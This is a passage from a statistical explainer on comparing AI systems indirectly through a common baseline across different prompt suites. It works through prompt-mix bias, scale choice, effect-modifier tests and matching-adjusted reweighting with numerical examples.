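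Collecting more prompts with the same mixes would make the analyst more confident of the same wrong answer. With 40,000 prompts in each suite, the interval would shrink to between 3.7 and 5.1. The bias can also work against A. If suite 1 had been 30% coding and suite 2 70%, the bias would have been −6.4 points, making A look worse than it was. In the example, each developer's suite leans towards the task on which its own system has the larger gap.

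The 16-point difference between two tasks is invented, but models do have quite uneven strengths. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) used users' choices between models' answers to compare rankings across categories of prompt. None of the eight Claude models in the data reached the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. The paper notes that some demanding tasks make up so little of the data that a model can excel at them with little effect on its overall rank. A model's rank among many others is not the same as its gap over one baseline, but when its rank changes that much between categories, its gap over most possible baselines probably changes too.

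Chaimani and colleagues use a medical example with almost the same structure. In one set of trials, 80% of patients are moderately obese and 20% severely obese, and in the other the proportions are reversed. They conclude that the indirect comparison would probably be invalid if severity is an important effect modifier.

With more than two kinds of prompt, the bias is the sum, over all kinds, of the difference in shares times A's gap on that kind. For a numerical feature, Phillippo and colleagues assume that the gap changes linearly with the feature, so the bias is the slope times the difference in averages. If A's gap shrank by 2 points for every extra 1,000 words in a prompt, and the prompts in suite 1 were 1,500 words shorter on average, A's lead would come out 3 points too high. If the relationship is curved, two suites with the same average length can still give different gaps.

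The analyst in the example can work out both factors in the formula, using A's results on suite 1 for the 16-point difference between tasks and the summary of suite 2 for its share of coding prompts. With only one feature that takes two values, the analyst can correct the bias by subtracting 6.4 points. Matching several features at once requires weighting every prompt.

The unanchored comparison happens to be more accurate here. A's 68.2% minus B's 67.8% is 0.4 points, which is closer to −2.0 than the anchored estimate of 4.4. This is because C scores 10 points lower on coding than on writing, so suite 1's extra coding prompts lower A's raw score by 0.4 × 10 = 4 points while raising its gap by 6.4, and the two errors partly cancel. If C had scored 10 points higher on coding, the errors would have added up to 10.4 points. The analyst could check which case applies by looking at the results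 by task, but those results would also be enough to correct the anchored estimate.

### Features that do no harm

The bias is a product, so it disappears if either factor is zero.

The task would be purely prognostic if A had passed 62% of coding prompts and 72% of writing prompts, 12 points more than C on each. A's pass rate would then rise from 65% on suite 1 to 69% on prompts with suite 2's mix, but C's would also rise by 4 points, from 53% to 57%, so the gap would stay at 12 points. Subtracting B's gap of 10.8 points would give A a lead of 1.2 points over B, which is correct for suite 2's mix even though the suites have very different shares of coding.

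An effect modifier also adds no bias if it has the same share in both suites. Suppose half the prompts in each suite are in French, and A's gap is 22 points on English prompts and 8.4 on French ones. Language changes A's gap by 13.6 points, but the difference in shares is zero, so language adds no bias. The 6.4 points of bias from the task would remain.

Matching the shares of each feature separately isn't always enough. Suppose two suites are each half coding and half writing, and half English and half French. In suite 1 all the French prompts ask for code, and in suite 2 they all ask for writing. If A's gap is 20 points on everything except French writing, where it is zero, then its overall gap is 20 points on suite 1 and 10 on suite 2. A summary listing only the shares of each task and language would show no difference between the suites. Phillippo and colleagues describe the same problem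 in trials, which often publish the average of each patient characteristic but not how the characteristics are related. The analyst then has to assume either that the combinations don't matter or that they are similar in both trials.

Chaimani and colleagues call the general requirement transitivity, a broader idea than the transitivity of a judge's preferences. The two sets of trials must be alike, on average, in everything that changes the effects. Chaimani and colleagues also describe this as requiring that a single trial could have included all the treatments. For AI systems, this means that A, B and C must all be able to attempt the same prompts. If a fifth of suite 1 is questions about images and B accepts only text, no adjustment can show how B would have done on suite 1. The analyst would have to leave out the image questions and state that the comparison covers only text.

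### The choice of scale

So far the gaps have been in percentage points, but Bucher's method works on other scales too. According to *Methods for Indirect Treatment Comparison*, the original version used odds ratios, and later users extended it to differences in risk and several other measures. Green (2026), in *Population-Adjusted Indirect Treatment Comparison with the outstandR Package in R*, writes the gap in a general form, which for A, B and C becomes

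A − B = [g(A's pass rate) − g(C's)] − [g(B's pass rate) − g(C's)],

where the first bracket uses suite 1 and the second uses suite 2. The function g sets the scale. It leaves the pass rates alone if the scale is points, turns them into the logarithm of the odds of passing for log-odds, and takes their plain logarithm for ratios.

A prompt trait can be an effect modifier in points without being one in log-odds. Suppose C passes 50% of hard prompts and 90% of easy ones, and A multiplies the odds of passing by 7/3 on both. On hard prompts, C's odds are 1 to 1, so A's are 7 to 3 and A passes 70%. On easy prompts, C's odds are 9 to 1, so A's are 21 to 1 and A passes 95.5%. A's gap over C is 20 points on hard prompts and 5.5 on easy ones, so difficulty is a strong effect modifier in points. In log-odds, the gap is 0.85 on both, so difficulty is only prognostic.

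*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if a treatment and a patient characteristic both affect the outcome, the characteristic modifies the treatment's effect measured as a difference, as a ratio, or both. So if A and C really do differ, any feature that makes prompts harder is an effect modifier in points, in ratios of pass rates, or in both.

The choice can even change which system ranks higher. Suppose C passes 40% of one suite and A passes 60%, while on another suite C passes 80% and B passes 90%.

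| Scale | A against C | B against C | Indirect result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +20 | +10 | A ahead by 10 points |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 2.25 | A and B equal |
| Ratio of pass rates | 1.50 | 1.125 | A passes a third more prompts |
| Ratio of error rates | 0.67 | 0.50 | A fails a third more prompts |

Norton, Miller and colleagues prove in *Rank Reversal in Indirect Comparisons* that differences, ratios and odds ratios can rank treatments very differently in this way. The last two rows can't both be true of the same set of prompts. *Indirect comparison* (2009) found such a contradiction when comparing two multiple sclerosis drugs, natalizumab and interferon beta-1b. By the ratio of risks, natalizumab was 30% better at preventing disease progression but 16% worse at keeping patients free of progression, which is the same outcome described the other way round. The odds ratios,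 0.83 for progression and 1.21 for no progression, agreed with each other because each is 1 divided by the other.

Percentage points are easy to understand. A lead of 4 points means four more successes in every hundred prompts, which a buyer can weigh against a difference in price. The gap over a whole suite is also exactly the average of the gaps on its parts, weighted by their shares, so the bias formula needs no approximation. The main weakness is that pass rates cannot exceed 100%. In the table, adding A's 20-point gap to C's 80% on the second suite gives A a pass rate of 100%, and any larger gap would give an impossible result. When C does well on one suite and badly on the other, part of the difference between the gaps may reflect how much room C left for improvement.

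Log-odds have no ceiling, and they give the same answer whether one counts passes or failures. They are a good choice when the prompts differ mainly in difficulty and A probably improves the odds about equally on easy and hard ones. The analyst can use the prompt-level data for suite 1 to check this for A, but not for B. But few buyers think in log-odds, and the odds ratio for a whole suite isn't the average of the odds ratios for its parts, even after taking logarithms.

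Ratios of error rates suit systems that rarely fail. If C fails on 2% of prompts and A on 1%, "half as many errors" is more informative than "one point better". A ratio of violation rates, like the one behind AILuminate's grades, is also a natural choice for safety tests. But the result depends on whether you count failures or successes. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* gives the example of a medical model that detects 75% of cases in one group of patients and 90% in another. The ratio of detection rates is 0.83, within the paper's margin for treating the groups as equivalent, but the ratio of missed cases is 2.5, far outside it. Ratios of error rates are also unstable when C makes few errors.

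Changing the scale doesn't remove the bias in the coding and writing example. A's odds of passing are 2.33 times C's on coding and 1.19 times C's on writing, so the gap in log-odds also depends on the task. The indirect odds ratio of A to B, calculated from the suite totals, is 1.20, which favours A, but the correct ratio on suite 2's mix is 0.91, which favours B. For error rates, the indirect estimate is that A makes 10% fewer errors than B, when it actually makes 6% more. The bias has the same cause on these scales, although the formula in points doesn't carry over exactly.

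Phillippo and colleagues recommend choosing the scale based on knowledge of the subject, and using the standard one for the outcome unless there is a thorough justification for another. They also reject the claim that MAIC doesn't depend on a scale, because the subtraction after the weighting still assumes that effects add up on a particular one. Evaluations of AI systems mostly report percentages, but that convention doesn't show that gaps in percentage points stay constant across prompts of different difficulty. The analyst should therefore choose the scale before calculating A's lead, then repeat the calculation on a second scale. If different systems are ahead on the two scales, as in the table above, the data alone don't determine which system is better.

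The Bradley–Terry model expresses win rates against C in log-odds, and many leaderboards convert its strengths into ratings like those used in chess. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on a French site that compares language models, uses the common convention that a lead of 400 rating points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. It also sets the average rating of all the models to 1,000. That average is only a reference point, so ratings from two sites with different sets of models aren't directly comparable. Suppose A has 1,100 on one site, where C has 1,000, and B has 1,140 on another, where C has 1,080. B's rating is higher, but A leads C by 100 points and B leads C by only 60. Bucher's subtraction puts A ahead by 40 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 56% against B.

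A different prompt mix biases this estimate as well, because different models are better at different prompts. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) therefore trains a language model to predict a separate set of Bradley–Terry strengths for each prompt. Suppose suite 1 is 70% coding and 30% writing, and suite 2 is the reverse. If A beats C on 75% of coding prompts and 55% of writing prompts, it beats C on 69% of suite 1. If B beats C on 64% of suite 2, the Bradley–Terry calculation gives A a 56% win rate against B. But A would beat C on only 61% of suite 2, and using that figure instead of 69% lowers A's estimated win rate against B to 47%.

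## Finding out which prompt features change the gap

The coding and writing example assumes the analyst already knows that the task changes A's gap. With real suites, the analyst has to find this out. The bias formula covers only features that someone has thought of, labelled in both suites and tested on the results of suite 1.

### Listing the candidates

The analyst should write the list of features before looking at how A and C did on each kind of prompt. There are dozens of ways to split 4,000 prompts, and some will favour A over B by chance. An analyst who picks the features after seeing the results can therefore pick ones that give the answer they want.

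Researchers in drug assessment have the same rule but follow it poorly. According to *Increasing transparency in indirect treatment comparisons*, a review of guidance and practice, NICE asks companies to identify possible effect modifiers before the analysis by reviewing the subject or talking to clinical experts. The German and French agencies also ask for statistical tests, and the German agency names features to examine, including age, sex and severity of disease. But only 17 of the 511 articles from the review's database search mentioned how variables were selected, and the review found no systematic approach among them.

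For prompts, a starting list might look like this.

| Feature | Why it could change the gap | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Developers train harder for some tasks than for others | One main task per prompt |
| Language | Systems have seen very different amounts of text in each language | The language of the prompt and of the answer it asks for |
| Difficulty | Easy prompts leave little room above C | A rating that doesn't use the results of A, B or C |
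| Length | Systems differ in how well they use long inputs | A word count from one tool |
| Number of turns | Some systems lose track of earlier instructions | User messages before the graded answer |
| Answer format | Some systems handle lettered options better than free text | The format, and the position of any correct option |
| Hazard type | Developers guard against some harms more strictly | A category from a published list |

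*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which sorts questions from 54 existing benchmarks into one scheme called BenchHub, suggests a few more features: the subject, the skill a question calls for, whether it requires tools, and whether it depends on knowledge of a particular culture. The analyst can adjust only for features included in the summary of suite 2, but the others still belong on the list because they show what the adjustment leaves out.

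Difficulty ratings have to come from a source other than C's results, such as the people who wrote the prompts or the pass rates of other systems, and the same source has to cover both suites. Whether C passed is the obvious measure of difficulty, but it distorts the comparison because A can't do worse than C on a prompt that C failed, or better on one that C passed. Suppose A and C were equally good, each passed half the prompts, and they disagreed on 30% of them by luck. A's gap would be 30 points on the prompts C failed and −30 on the prompts C passed, so difficulty would look like a large effect modifier.

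### Labelling both suites by one rule

A suite's name is a poor guide to what it contains. BenchHub's labels place 65.1% of the English questions outside their benchmark's stated subjects. Suites with similar names can also have different mixes of subjects. MMLU in English leans towards the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of KMMLU, a Korean exam of the same type, is science, technology and mathematics.

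Developers may also define the same label differently. One might file a request to document a function under coding, and another might file it under writing. The analyst can't relabel suite 2 without its prompts, but can relabel suite 1 by whatever rule B's developer describes. Even better, B's developer could run the analyst's labelling tool on the private prompts and publish only the share of prompts under each label, without revealing any prompts.

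With thousands of prompts, a language model will usually do the labelling, and it will make mistakes. BenchHub's labelling model matched the reference labels 98.6% of the time on whether a question is specific to a culture and 96.7% on skill, but only 87.1% on subject.

Errors at that rate can change which system appears to be ahead. If the tool mislabels 10% of coding prompts and 10% of writing prompts, regardless of how A and C did on them, the share of coding appears to be 66% in suite 1 and 34% in suite 2, instead of 70% and 30%. Each labelled group also contains some prompts of the other kind, so A's gap appears to differ by 12 points between the tasks instead of 16. The bias formula then gives 0.32 × 12, or 3.8 points, when the true figure is 6.4. Subtracting 3.8 points would still leave A ahead by 0.6, although A is really 2 points behind.

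The analyst can estimate the error rates by checking a few hundred prompts by hand. To recover the true coding share, the analyst subtracts the rate at which writing prompts get the coding label from the labeled coding share, then divides the result by one minus the sum of the two error rates. For suite 1, this gives (0.66 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.70. The correction works for suite 2 only if the tool makes mistakes there at the same rates, so the analyst can also ask B's developer to check this.

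Many prompts belong to more than one category, which is why *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) gave up on ranking models by category in a large set of Chatbot Arena votes. Overlapping labels are workable if each one is a separate yes-or-no feature. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recommend treating each tag as its own question and looking at combinations only when they are of interest themselves. An indirect comparison requires somewhat more attention to combinations than that, as the earlier example of French coding and French writing prompts showed.

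### Testing whether a feature changes A's gap

For prompt i in suite 1, let Dᵢ be A's result minus C's, which is 1, 0 or −1. The test is a regression of this difference on the feature:

Dᵢ = a + b × Tᵢ + error,

where Tᵢ is 1 for a coding prompt and 0 for a writing prompt. The constant a is A's gap on writing, which is 4 points, and b is how much larger the gap is on coding, which is 16. If b were zero, the task would not be an effect modifier in percentage points. For a numerical feature such as length, b is the change in the gap per extra word. Using the difference on each prompt keeps the benefit of pairing, which Zhang and colleagues also point out in their version of this estimate.

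With a single yes-or-no feature, b is just the difference between two gaps, and its standard error follows from theirs. Suite 1 has 2,800 coding prompts and 1,200 writing prompts. If A and C disagree on 30% of each kind, the formula from the previous section gives standard errors of

√[(0.30 − 0.20²) / 2,800] = 0.96 points for coding and

√[(0.30 − 0.04²) / 1,200] = 1.58 points for writing.

The standard error of b is √(0.96² + 1.58²), or about 1.8 points. The estimate of 16 is more than eight times as large, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 12.4 to 19.6. (Regression software should use robust standard errors, because the differences are not equally scattered on the two tasks, and clustered ones if the prompts come in families.)

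Now suppose suite 1 had only 200 prompts, 140 for coding and 60 for writing, and gave the same pass rates. The standard error of b would be about 8.3 points, and the interval would run from −0.2 to 32.2. The p-value would be 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. An analyst who took this as evidence that the task doesn't matter would leave all 6.4 points of bias in the estimate.

A nonsignificant result shows only that the suite was too small to rule out a difference of zero. With 200 prompts and a true difference of 16 points, the test would reach significance about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 420 prompts. A suite of 4,000 prompts has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points, so a modest effect modifier can go undetected even in a suite that large.

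These tests need so many prompts because they compare two parts of a suite with each other. If a share s of the prompts is coding, the variance of b is roughly 1/[s(1 − s)] times that of the overall gap. This ratio is about 4.8 here and never less than 4, and it rises steeply when one kind of prompt is rare. If only 5% of the 4,000 prompts asked for writing, the standard error of b would be 4.0 points.

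Estimating how much bias the data allow is more useful than testing whether b is significant. The shares of coding differ by 0.4 between the suites, so multiplying the interval for b by 0.4 gives the range of possible bias. With 4,000 prompts, the bias lies between about 5.0 and 7.8 points. With 200, it could be anywhere from zero to 13 points, and 13 is three times A's apparent lead. The same calculation can also show that a feature causes little bias. If its interval ran from −2 to 3 points, the bias could be no larger than about 1 point in either direction.

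When people have to grade the answers, a larger suite may cost too much. Zhang and colleagues propose grading a random subset by hand and having a language model judge every answer. For each kind of prompt, they adjust the hand-graded average for the difference between the judge's average on the subset and its average on all prompts of that kind. This adjustment averages out to zero even if the judge is biased, so a poor judge saves less work but doesn't distort the result. On eight benchmarks, the method made estimates of a single model's pass rate in each category 2.7 to 11 times as efficient. They also derive a version for the gap between two models but didn't test it.

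### Testing many features at once

An analyst who tests 20 features that have no effect, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with a threshold, which is 5% times its position in the list divided by the number of tests. The last p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, as do all those before it. On average, no more than 5% of the findings made this way are false.

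The correction hardly matters for some findings. *Who Defines "Best"?* compared each model's win rate in a category with its win rate outside that category. The largest deviation, for minimax-m1 on mathematics, was more than eight standard errors.

The procedure is a good safeguard against reporting effect modifiers that don't exist, but a bad way to choose which features to adjust for, because the test already misses real modifiers and the procedure makes it miss more. *Increasing transparency in indirect treatment comparisons* explains that leaving out a real effect modifier biases the estimate, while including a feature that isn't one makes the estimate less precise. An analyst with thousands of prompts can usually accept some loss of precision, so it is sensible to adjust for the features that had good reasons behind them from the start, even where the test is inconclusive, and to check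 any surprising result among the other candidates on new prompts.

Prompt features can also be correlated. If the coding prompts in suite 1 are longer than the writing prompts, A's gap may seem larger on long prompts even when only the task affects it. Including both features in one regression separates their effects, provided the suite has enough short coding prompts and long writing prompts.

### B's gap may depend on other features

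None of this is evidence about B, which never answered a prompt in suite 1. In the example, B's gap is 8 points on coding and 12 on writing, so it is smaller on coding, while A's is larger. The summary of suite 2 gives only the average of 10.8. If the analyst assumed that coding adds 16 points to B's gap too, they would predict a gap of 10.8 + 0.4 × 16 = 17.2 points on suite 1's mix, when the true gap is 9.2.

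The analyst can avoid the problem by comparing the systems on suite 2's mix, where B's gap is already known. For any other mix, the best evidence would be B's and C's results by task, which B's developer could publish without releasing the prompts.

### How much gaps vary in practice

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats a score as a sum of parts, including one for the system, one for the prompt and one for the pairing of the two. The part for the pairing, called an interaction, makes the gap vary from prompt to prompt. A single run can't fully separate interactions from luck, so the paper uses three.

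*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) measured interactions between models and games. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 two-player card betting games generated by software. The researchers estimated each model's strength on each game, in chips won, and removed the variation due to chance. The variance from the interaction was 0.34 times the variance in the models' overall strength (95% interval 0.20 to 0.54). In standard deviations, a model's strength on one game typically differed from its own average by a little over half as much as the models differed from one another. One very weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, accounts for much of the variation in overall strength. Without it, the variance ratio is 0.65, with a very wide interval (0.14 to 1.31).

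Much of this variation would average out over a suite of many games. An indirect comparison is biased by the part that depends on features more common in one suite than in the other. Shadarevian and colleagues tested five measures of complexity for each of the twelve models, and 11 of the 60 effects were significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Six of the 11 concerned how much the best move depends on what happens later in the game. The gap between the best and worst models was considerably wider on harder games, at 5.6 chips per game on the eight most complex compared with 3.3 over all 50. Part of this 70% increase came from larger stakes in the harder games, and after adjusting for stakes the increase was 35%.

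BenchHub shows roughly how much the gap between two models varies by subject on ordinary prompts. Among 15 open-weight models, pairs within 5 points of each other overall had a median difference of 1.24 points on the English questions, but the typical difference within a single subject was 4.70 points. In 29.5% of all pairs, the model that scored higher on science questions scored lower on art and sports questions.

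In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) analysed about 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Among ten models, Qwen-Max ranked second on complex coding prompts (95% interval first to third) and ninth on creative ones (fourth to tenth). Grok-4 ranked last on the coding prompts and first on the creative ones, and neither interval included any other rank. These ranks depend on the model's assumption that the effects of several tags add together. Most other differences between categories were too uncertain to settle an order.

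The same paper examined prompt length, using an older set of 55,000 votes on five models. The estimated ranking changed with length, but the models showed no statistically significant differences in how length affected them. Beyond 1,127 tokens, the data were insufficient to rank the models. As with the suite of 200 prompts, length may still matter.

The gap between two systems can depend on features that few analysts would think to list, such as which letter marks the correct option. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. On 250 questions about humorous edits to names, two variants of Mistral 7B differed by only four correct answers. But one was about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35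 points better when it was C. The researchers picked this pair to illustrate the effect, so it isn't typical. In a separate test of 18 models, the effect of the correct option's letter was stronger when the software scored the option's letter than when it scored the option's text. Suites that differ in how often each letter is correct could therefore favour different systems, even if their questions were equally hard and covered the same subjects.

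### Differential item functioning

Educational testing has its own name for this kind of problem. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people from two groups who are equally able have different chances of answering it correctly. The usual starting point is the Rasch model:

log-odds that system m passes prompt i = ability of m + easiness of i.

If A and C both follow this model, easiness cancels when we subtract C's log-odds from A's, so the gap is the same on every prompt. DIF adds a term for the combination of prompt and group, and that term doesn't cancel. If we treat A and C as two groups, a prompt feature that predicts the extra term is an effect modifier on the log-odds scale. An analyst with one answer per prompt can test for an effect modifier, because many prompts share the feature, but can hardly test for DIF in a single prompt.

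Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used model families such as Llama and Qwen as the groups. They searched five benchmarks for questions with DIF, meaning questions that favoured some families after allowing for differences in ability. They then rescored the models on the half of the questions with the least DIF, weighted to keep the original mix of topics and difficulty. The overall rankings barely changed. But in four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other changed places, compared with 11% to 25% on random halves with the same mix. In the fifth, the low-DIF half changed the order of these pairs no more often than a random half did.

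They also looked for what the high-DIF questions had in common. Two language models labelled 250 such questions and 250 matched ones on thirteen content features. None of the ten yes-or-no features met the study's criteria. The largest difference was for questions about space and time, at 9.6 points using one model's labels but 0.8 using the other's. Something about the questions changed the gaps between families, but the obvious labels didn't capture it, which makes it harder to adjust for prompt mix. Finer labels might have captured it.

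The groups can also be languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, asked whether questions stay equally difficult when translated. They ran about 100 models on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and on a version of MMLU in seven. They estimated each question's difficulty separately in every language, then put the languages on one scale using the quarter of questions whose difficulty varied least across languages. On that scale, 48.3% of the MGSM questions and 31.8% of the MMLU questions were significantly harder or easier than in English, beyond what the overall difference between the languages would explain. For Swahili, this was true of 69% of the MMLU questions.

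These percentages compare versions of a question answered by the same models, so they don't show that language changes the gap between systems on half of all questions. If a poor translation lowers every model's log-odds equally, the shift is only prognostic on that scale, though it can still change the gap in percentage points. The study shows more directly that difficulty labels may not carry over between languages. Across the 11 languages of MGSM, the agreement in how questions ranked by difficulty was 0.54, where 1 is perfect and chance is near 0, so a rating made in English is a weak guide to the same prompt in Telugu. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better on translated questions.

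Language might change A's gap, because Gemma 2 9b and Mistral Large swapped places between English and French in the AILuminate results. The analyst still has to run the regression with language as the feature to find out whether it does.

### Does one general ability make the prompt mix unimportant?

Some researchers would expect the prompt mix to matter little, because systems that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The main component accounts for 79.4% of the variance in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) and 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers 19 models and five benchmarks. If one general ability underlies nearly every score, a better system should be better at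 code, prose and everything else.

That argument is about which system is better, but an indirect comparison also depends on how much better each one is than C. Suppose suite 1 contained only the hard prompts from the earlier example of scales, suite 2 contained only the easy ones, and A and B each had 7/3 times C's odds of passing. A's gap would be 20 points and B's 5.5, so subtracting them would put A ahead by 14.5 points, even though A and B are equally able and a single ability explains every score. Log-odds would correctly give zero here, but not if some prompts separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others do. *GENSTRAT* has a similar pattern, in which 38% of the variation in models' strength from game to game came from the stronger models gaining, and the weaker ones losing, on the same games.

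The high percentages also depend on which models and benchmarks are included. A collection that ranges from tiny models to the best available ones will show a large general factor, because the models differ so much in overall ability. Suppose scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points across such a collection, and the general factor explains 80% of the variance. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.2, or about 6.7 points, and part of it is noise. This is small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but larger than A's apparent lead of 4.4 points over B.

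The factor is weaker with other choices of test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that wasn't among the five benchmarks behind the 90% figure. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models a set of cognitive tasks, and the first component explained just 39% of the variance. A second dimension also passed the test for inclusion, but it disappeared when the analysis used a shorter list of twelve measures, so it isn't firmly established either.

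The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. General ability largely determines the order of systems that are far apart, which is why Zheng and Yang's overall rankings hardly changed. When systems are as close as A and B, most of their general ability cancels out in the comparison, so the prompt mix can easily determine which one ranks higher.

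## Reweighting one suite to match the other

A summary of suite 2 may give the average prompt length and the shares of several tasks and languages. Correcting Bucher's estimate for each feature separately would count some of the bias twice if, for example, coding prompts are also longer. Matching-adjusted indirect comparison (MAIC) adjusts for all the features together. It weights the prompts in suite 1 so that their averages match those published for suite 2, then recalculates A's gap.

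### The calculation

The analyst needs the features of every prompt in suite 1 and the results of A and C on each prompt. Suite 2 requires only the average of each feature and the gap between B and C.

1. Centre the features by subtracting suite 2's published average from each prompt's value. Call the centred values for prompt i xᵢ, with one number for each feature.
2. Give each prompt the weight wᵢ = exp(a·xᵢ), where a holds one coefficient for each feature, and a·xᵢ means multiplying each centred value by its coefficient and adding up the results.
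3. Find the a that makes the sum of the weights, Q(a) = Σ exp(a·xᵢ), as small as possible.
4. Check that the weighted averages of suite 1's features equal the published ones.
5. Calculate A's weighted gap, Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where Dᵢ is again A's result minus C's.
6. Subtract B's published gap.

Phillippo, Ades and colleagues (2016), in *Appendix D*, of the NICE document, carry out the whole procedure in a short piece of R code.

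In the coding and writing example, the only feature is 1 for a coding prompt and 0 for a writing prompt, and its average in suite 2 is 0.3. The centred values are therefore 0.7 for coding and −0.3 for writing, and the sum to minimise is

Q(a) = 2,800 × exp(0.7a) + 1,200 × exp(−0.3a).

When a is zero, every weight is 1 and the sum is 4,000. The sum is lowest, about 2,850, at a = −1.69, where each coding prompt has a weight of 0.31 and each writing prompt has a weight of 1.66. Only the ratio between the weights affects the result, so the analyst can rescale them to average 1.

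| | Coding | Writing | Whole suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in suite 1 | 2,800 | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| Rescaled weight | 0.43 | 2.33 | 1 on average |
| Prompts after weighting | 1,200 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| A's gap in points | 20 | 4 | 8.8 |

After weighting, A passes 65.8% of suite 1 and C passes 57.0%, so A's gap over C falls from 15.2 points to 8.8. Subtracting B's gap of 10.8 gives −2.0 points, which is correct for suite 2's mix. Converting the weighted pass rates to log-odds before subtracting gives an odds ratio of A to B of 0.91, which is also correct, whereas Bucher's method gave 1.20.

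Each weight here is the category's share of suite 2 divided by its share of suite 1. Coding makes up 30% of suite 2 and 70% of suite 1, so its weight is 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. The weight for writing is 70 ÷ 30, or 2.33. MAIC gives weights of this form whenever the features only sort prompts into separate categories. Pollsters do the same when their sample has too few young people, and a spreadsheet is enough to calculate the weights. The minimisation becomes useful when the features are numerical, or when they overlap and the summary gives only a separate average for each.

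### Why the minimum balances the averages

At the lowest point of Q, its slope is zero. The slope with respect to one feature's coefficient is the sum of xᵢ exp(a·xᵢ) over all prompts, which is the weighted sum of that centred feature. If this sum is zero, the weighted average of the centred feature is zero too, so the weighted average of the original feature equals the published one. Each feature has its own equation of this kind, and at the minimum they all hold. In the example, the equation is

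2,800 × 0.7 × (weight of coding) = 1,200 × 0.3 × (weight of writing),

which makes a coding prompt's weight 0.18 times a writing prompt's. As Remiro-Azócar (2022), in *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, points out, Q is also convex. It is shaped like a bowl, so standard software will find its one lowest point if there is one.

The exponential form comes from logistic regression. A prompt's weight is proportional to the odds that a prompt with its features belongs to suite 2 rather than suite 1, and logistic regression models the logarithm of those odds as a weighted sum of the features. Fitting this model usually requires prompt-level data from both suites. Signorovitch and colleagues avoided this by choosing coefficients that make suite 1's weighted feature averages match suite 2's averages. According to *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025), enforcing balance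 directly also tends to give more stable weights than modelling the odds.

Entropy balancing, a method from political science, gives the same weights as MAIC. Many sets of weights could match the published averages, and entropy balancing picks the set closest to equal weights. With n prompts and weights that add up to 1, it measures the distance from equality as Σ wᵢ log(n × wᵢ), which is zero when all the weights are the same. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2020) proved that the two methods are equivalent in *Equivalence of entropy balancing and the method of moments*. Entropy balancing comes down to minimising the logarithm of Q, apart from a constant, and the logarithm is lowest wherever Q is. *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing* (2020) also derives MAIC's weights from an entropy-balancing problem. The 2016 NICE document had earlier described closeness to equal weights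 as an extra constraint that should make entropy balancing at least as precise as MAIC.

So MAIC reweights the original suite as little as the matching allows, as measured by entropy. A different measure would give different weights. Remiro-Azócar describes a version by Jackson and colleagues that matches the same averages while keeping the effective sample size as large as possible, which improves precision but adds some bias.

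### Effective sample size and the new margin of error

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because the result depends more on some prompts than on others. The effective sample size expresses the loss as a number of equally weighted prompts:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In the example, the effective sample size is 4,000² ÷ (2,800 × 0.43² + 1,200 × 2.33²), or about 2,270. By Thorlund and Mills's formula, the indirect comparison is now about as precise as a head-to-head test on 1,450 prompts, down from 2,000 before the weighting. Phillippo and colleagues caution that the effective sample size is an approximation. It would be accurate if the weights were fixed in advance or unrelated to the results, but otherwise it is probably too low.

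A sandwich estimator, which works from the scatter actually seen in the data, gives the standard error of A's weighted gap. In its simplest form it is

√[Σ wᵢ² (Dᵢ − weighted gap)²] / Σ wᵢ.

If A and C disagree on 30% of prompts of each kind, the standard error of the weighted gap between them is 1.15 points, up from 0.83 without weights. The simple formula treats the weights as known, although the analyst calculated them from the same prompts. Accounting for this lowers the standard error to 1.14. Combining it with the 0.85 for B's gap gives a standard error of 1.42 points for the comparison, and a 95% interval from about −4.8 to +0.8.

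Bucher's interval, from 2.1 to 6.7, seemed to show that A was better. The new interval lies mostly on B's side, but it includes a tie and a very small lead for A.

The bootstrap is an alternative to the sandwich estimator. The analyst draws 4,000 prompts from suite 1 at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the weights and A's gap, and does this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of these gaps is the standard error. The analyst should draw each prompt together with both systems' results, and should draw whole families where prompts come in families. Remiro-Azócar prefers the bootstrap because most software for the sandwich estimator treats the estimated weights as fixed, and the sandwich estimator can be too small when the effective sample size is low.

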